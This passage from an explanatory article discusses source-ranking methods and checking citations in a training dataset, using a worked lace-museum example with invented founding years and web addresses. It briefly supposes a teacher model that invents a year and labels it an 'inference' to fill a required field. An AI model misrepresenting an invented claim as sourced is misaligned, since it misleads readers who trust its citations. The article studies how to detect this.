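| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

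The ranker was trained on other articles, with anti-documents among the wrong choices, and could also use the answering model's hidden states. It beat all 11 text-matching methods in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question form. Still, it missed the true source for nearly half the questions on average, and for more than four fifths of the indirect ones.

These scores don't directly measure how well the ranker distinguishes documents that support an answer from those that are merely similar. A ranking counts as a success if the true source is tenth, even if an anti-document is first. Every test question has a supporting document, so the test never requires the ranker to report that there is none, which would be the right result in the lace museum example. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the model learned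 the answer from it.

### Checking museum citations before training

Suppose the museum builder adds each page's web address to its record and trains a source-withheld student to give the year and the address. The lace museum's record now pairs 1968 with the museum's real website. A student that reproduced all 1,000 records would match the dataset's labels for every year and address, and so get a perfect score on a measure like that of Khalifa and colleagues. But 300 of the addresses would lead to pages that don't support the year.

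Adding a website address to every year, whether copied or invented, doesn't make the years more likely to be right. If 98% of copied years and 10% of invented ones are right, as assumed earlier, 71.6% of the years are right, the same as before the builder added the addresses. Yet a reader would reasonably trust "1968, according to the lace museum's website" more than a bare "1968", and would find nothing wrong by checking only that the website existed and belonged to the right museum.

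To make the addresses informative, the builder has to remove them from unsupported years before training, but the check used to find those years can be imperfect. Suppose it flags 240 of the 300 invented years and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 copied ones. About 91% of the 725 years that keep an address would be correct, compared with about 21% of the 275 that lose theirs.

The checker has to determine whether the page states or implies that the museum was founded in that year. A search for "1891" would also accept a page that gives 1891 only as the date of the building. The builder could test the checker on anti-documents, made by deleting the founding year from some of the pages that state it. If the checker still accepts the year, it is relying on the topic or its own memory.

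The labels also need an option for claims that have no source. *GenProve* (2026) requires a model to cite a source sentence for every factual statement and to label the link as quotation, compression or inference. None of these labels fits an invented year, so a teacher that invents one might label it an inference, much as a model fills in a required field when it has no value to give. *CiteEval* (2025) has a category for statements that rest only on the model's own knowledge, but it classes a sentence as coming from the documents even if they support only part of it. "The lace museum, founded in 1968, opens from April to October" would count as coming from the documents if the page gave the months but not the year. The builder should therefore check each claim separately.

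If the page doesn't support a year, the builder can record only that the year came from the teacher's memory or a guess. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn that training on model-written text adds a second layer of unknown sources, since few developers disclose what their models were trained on. The teacher could name a source for 1968, but the builder would still have to find that source and check that it supports the year.

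As with blanks for missing years, correct labels would teach a source-withheld student when to leave out the address only if the student could tell from the questions which museums were likely to lack a source. To teach it more than that, the builder would have to test what the student can recall, as Shen and colleagues did, and set the labels to match.
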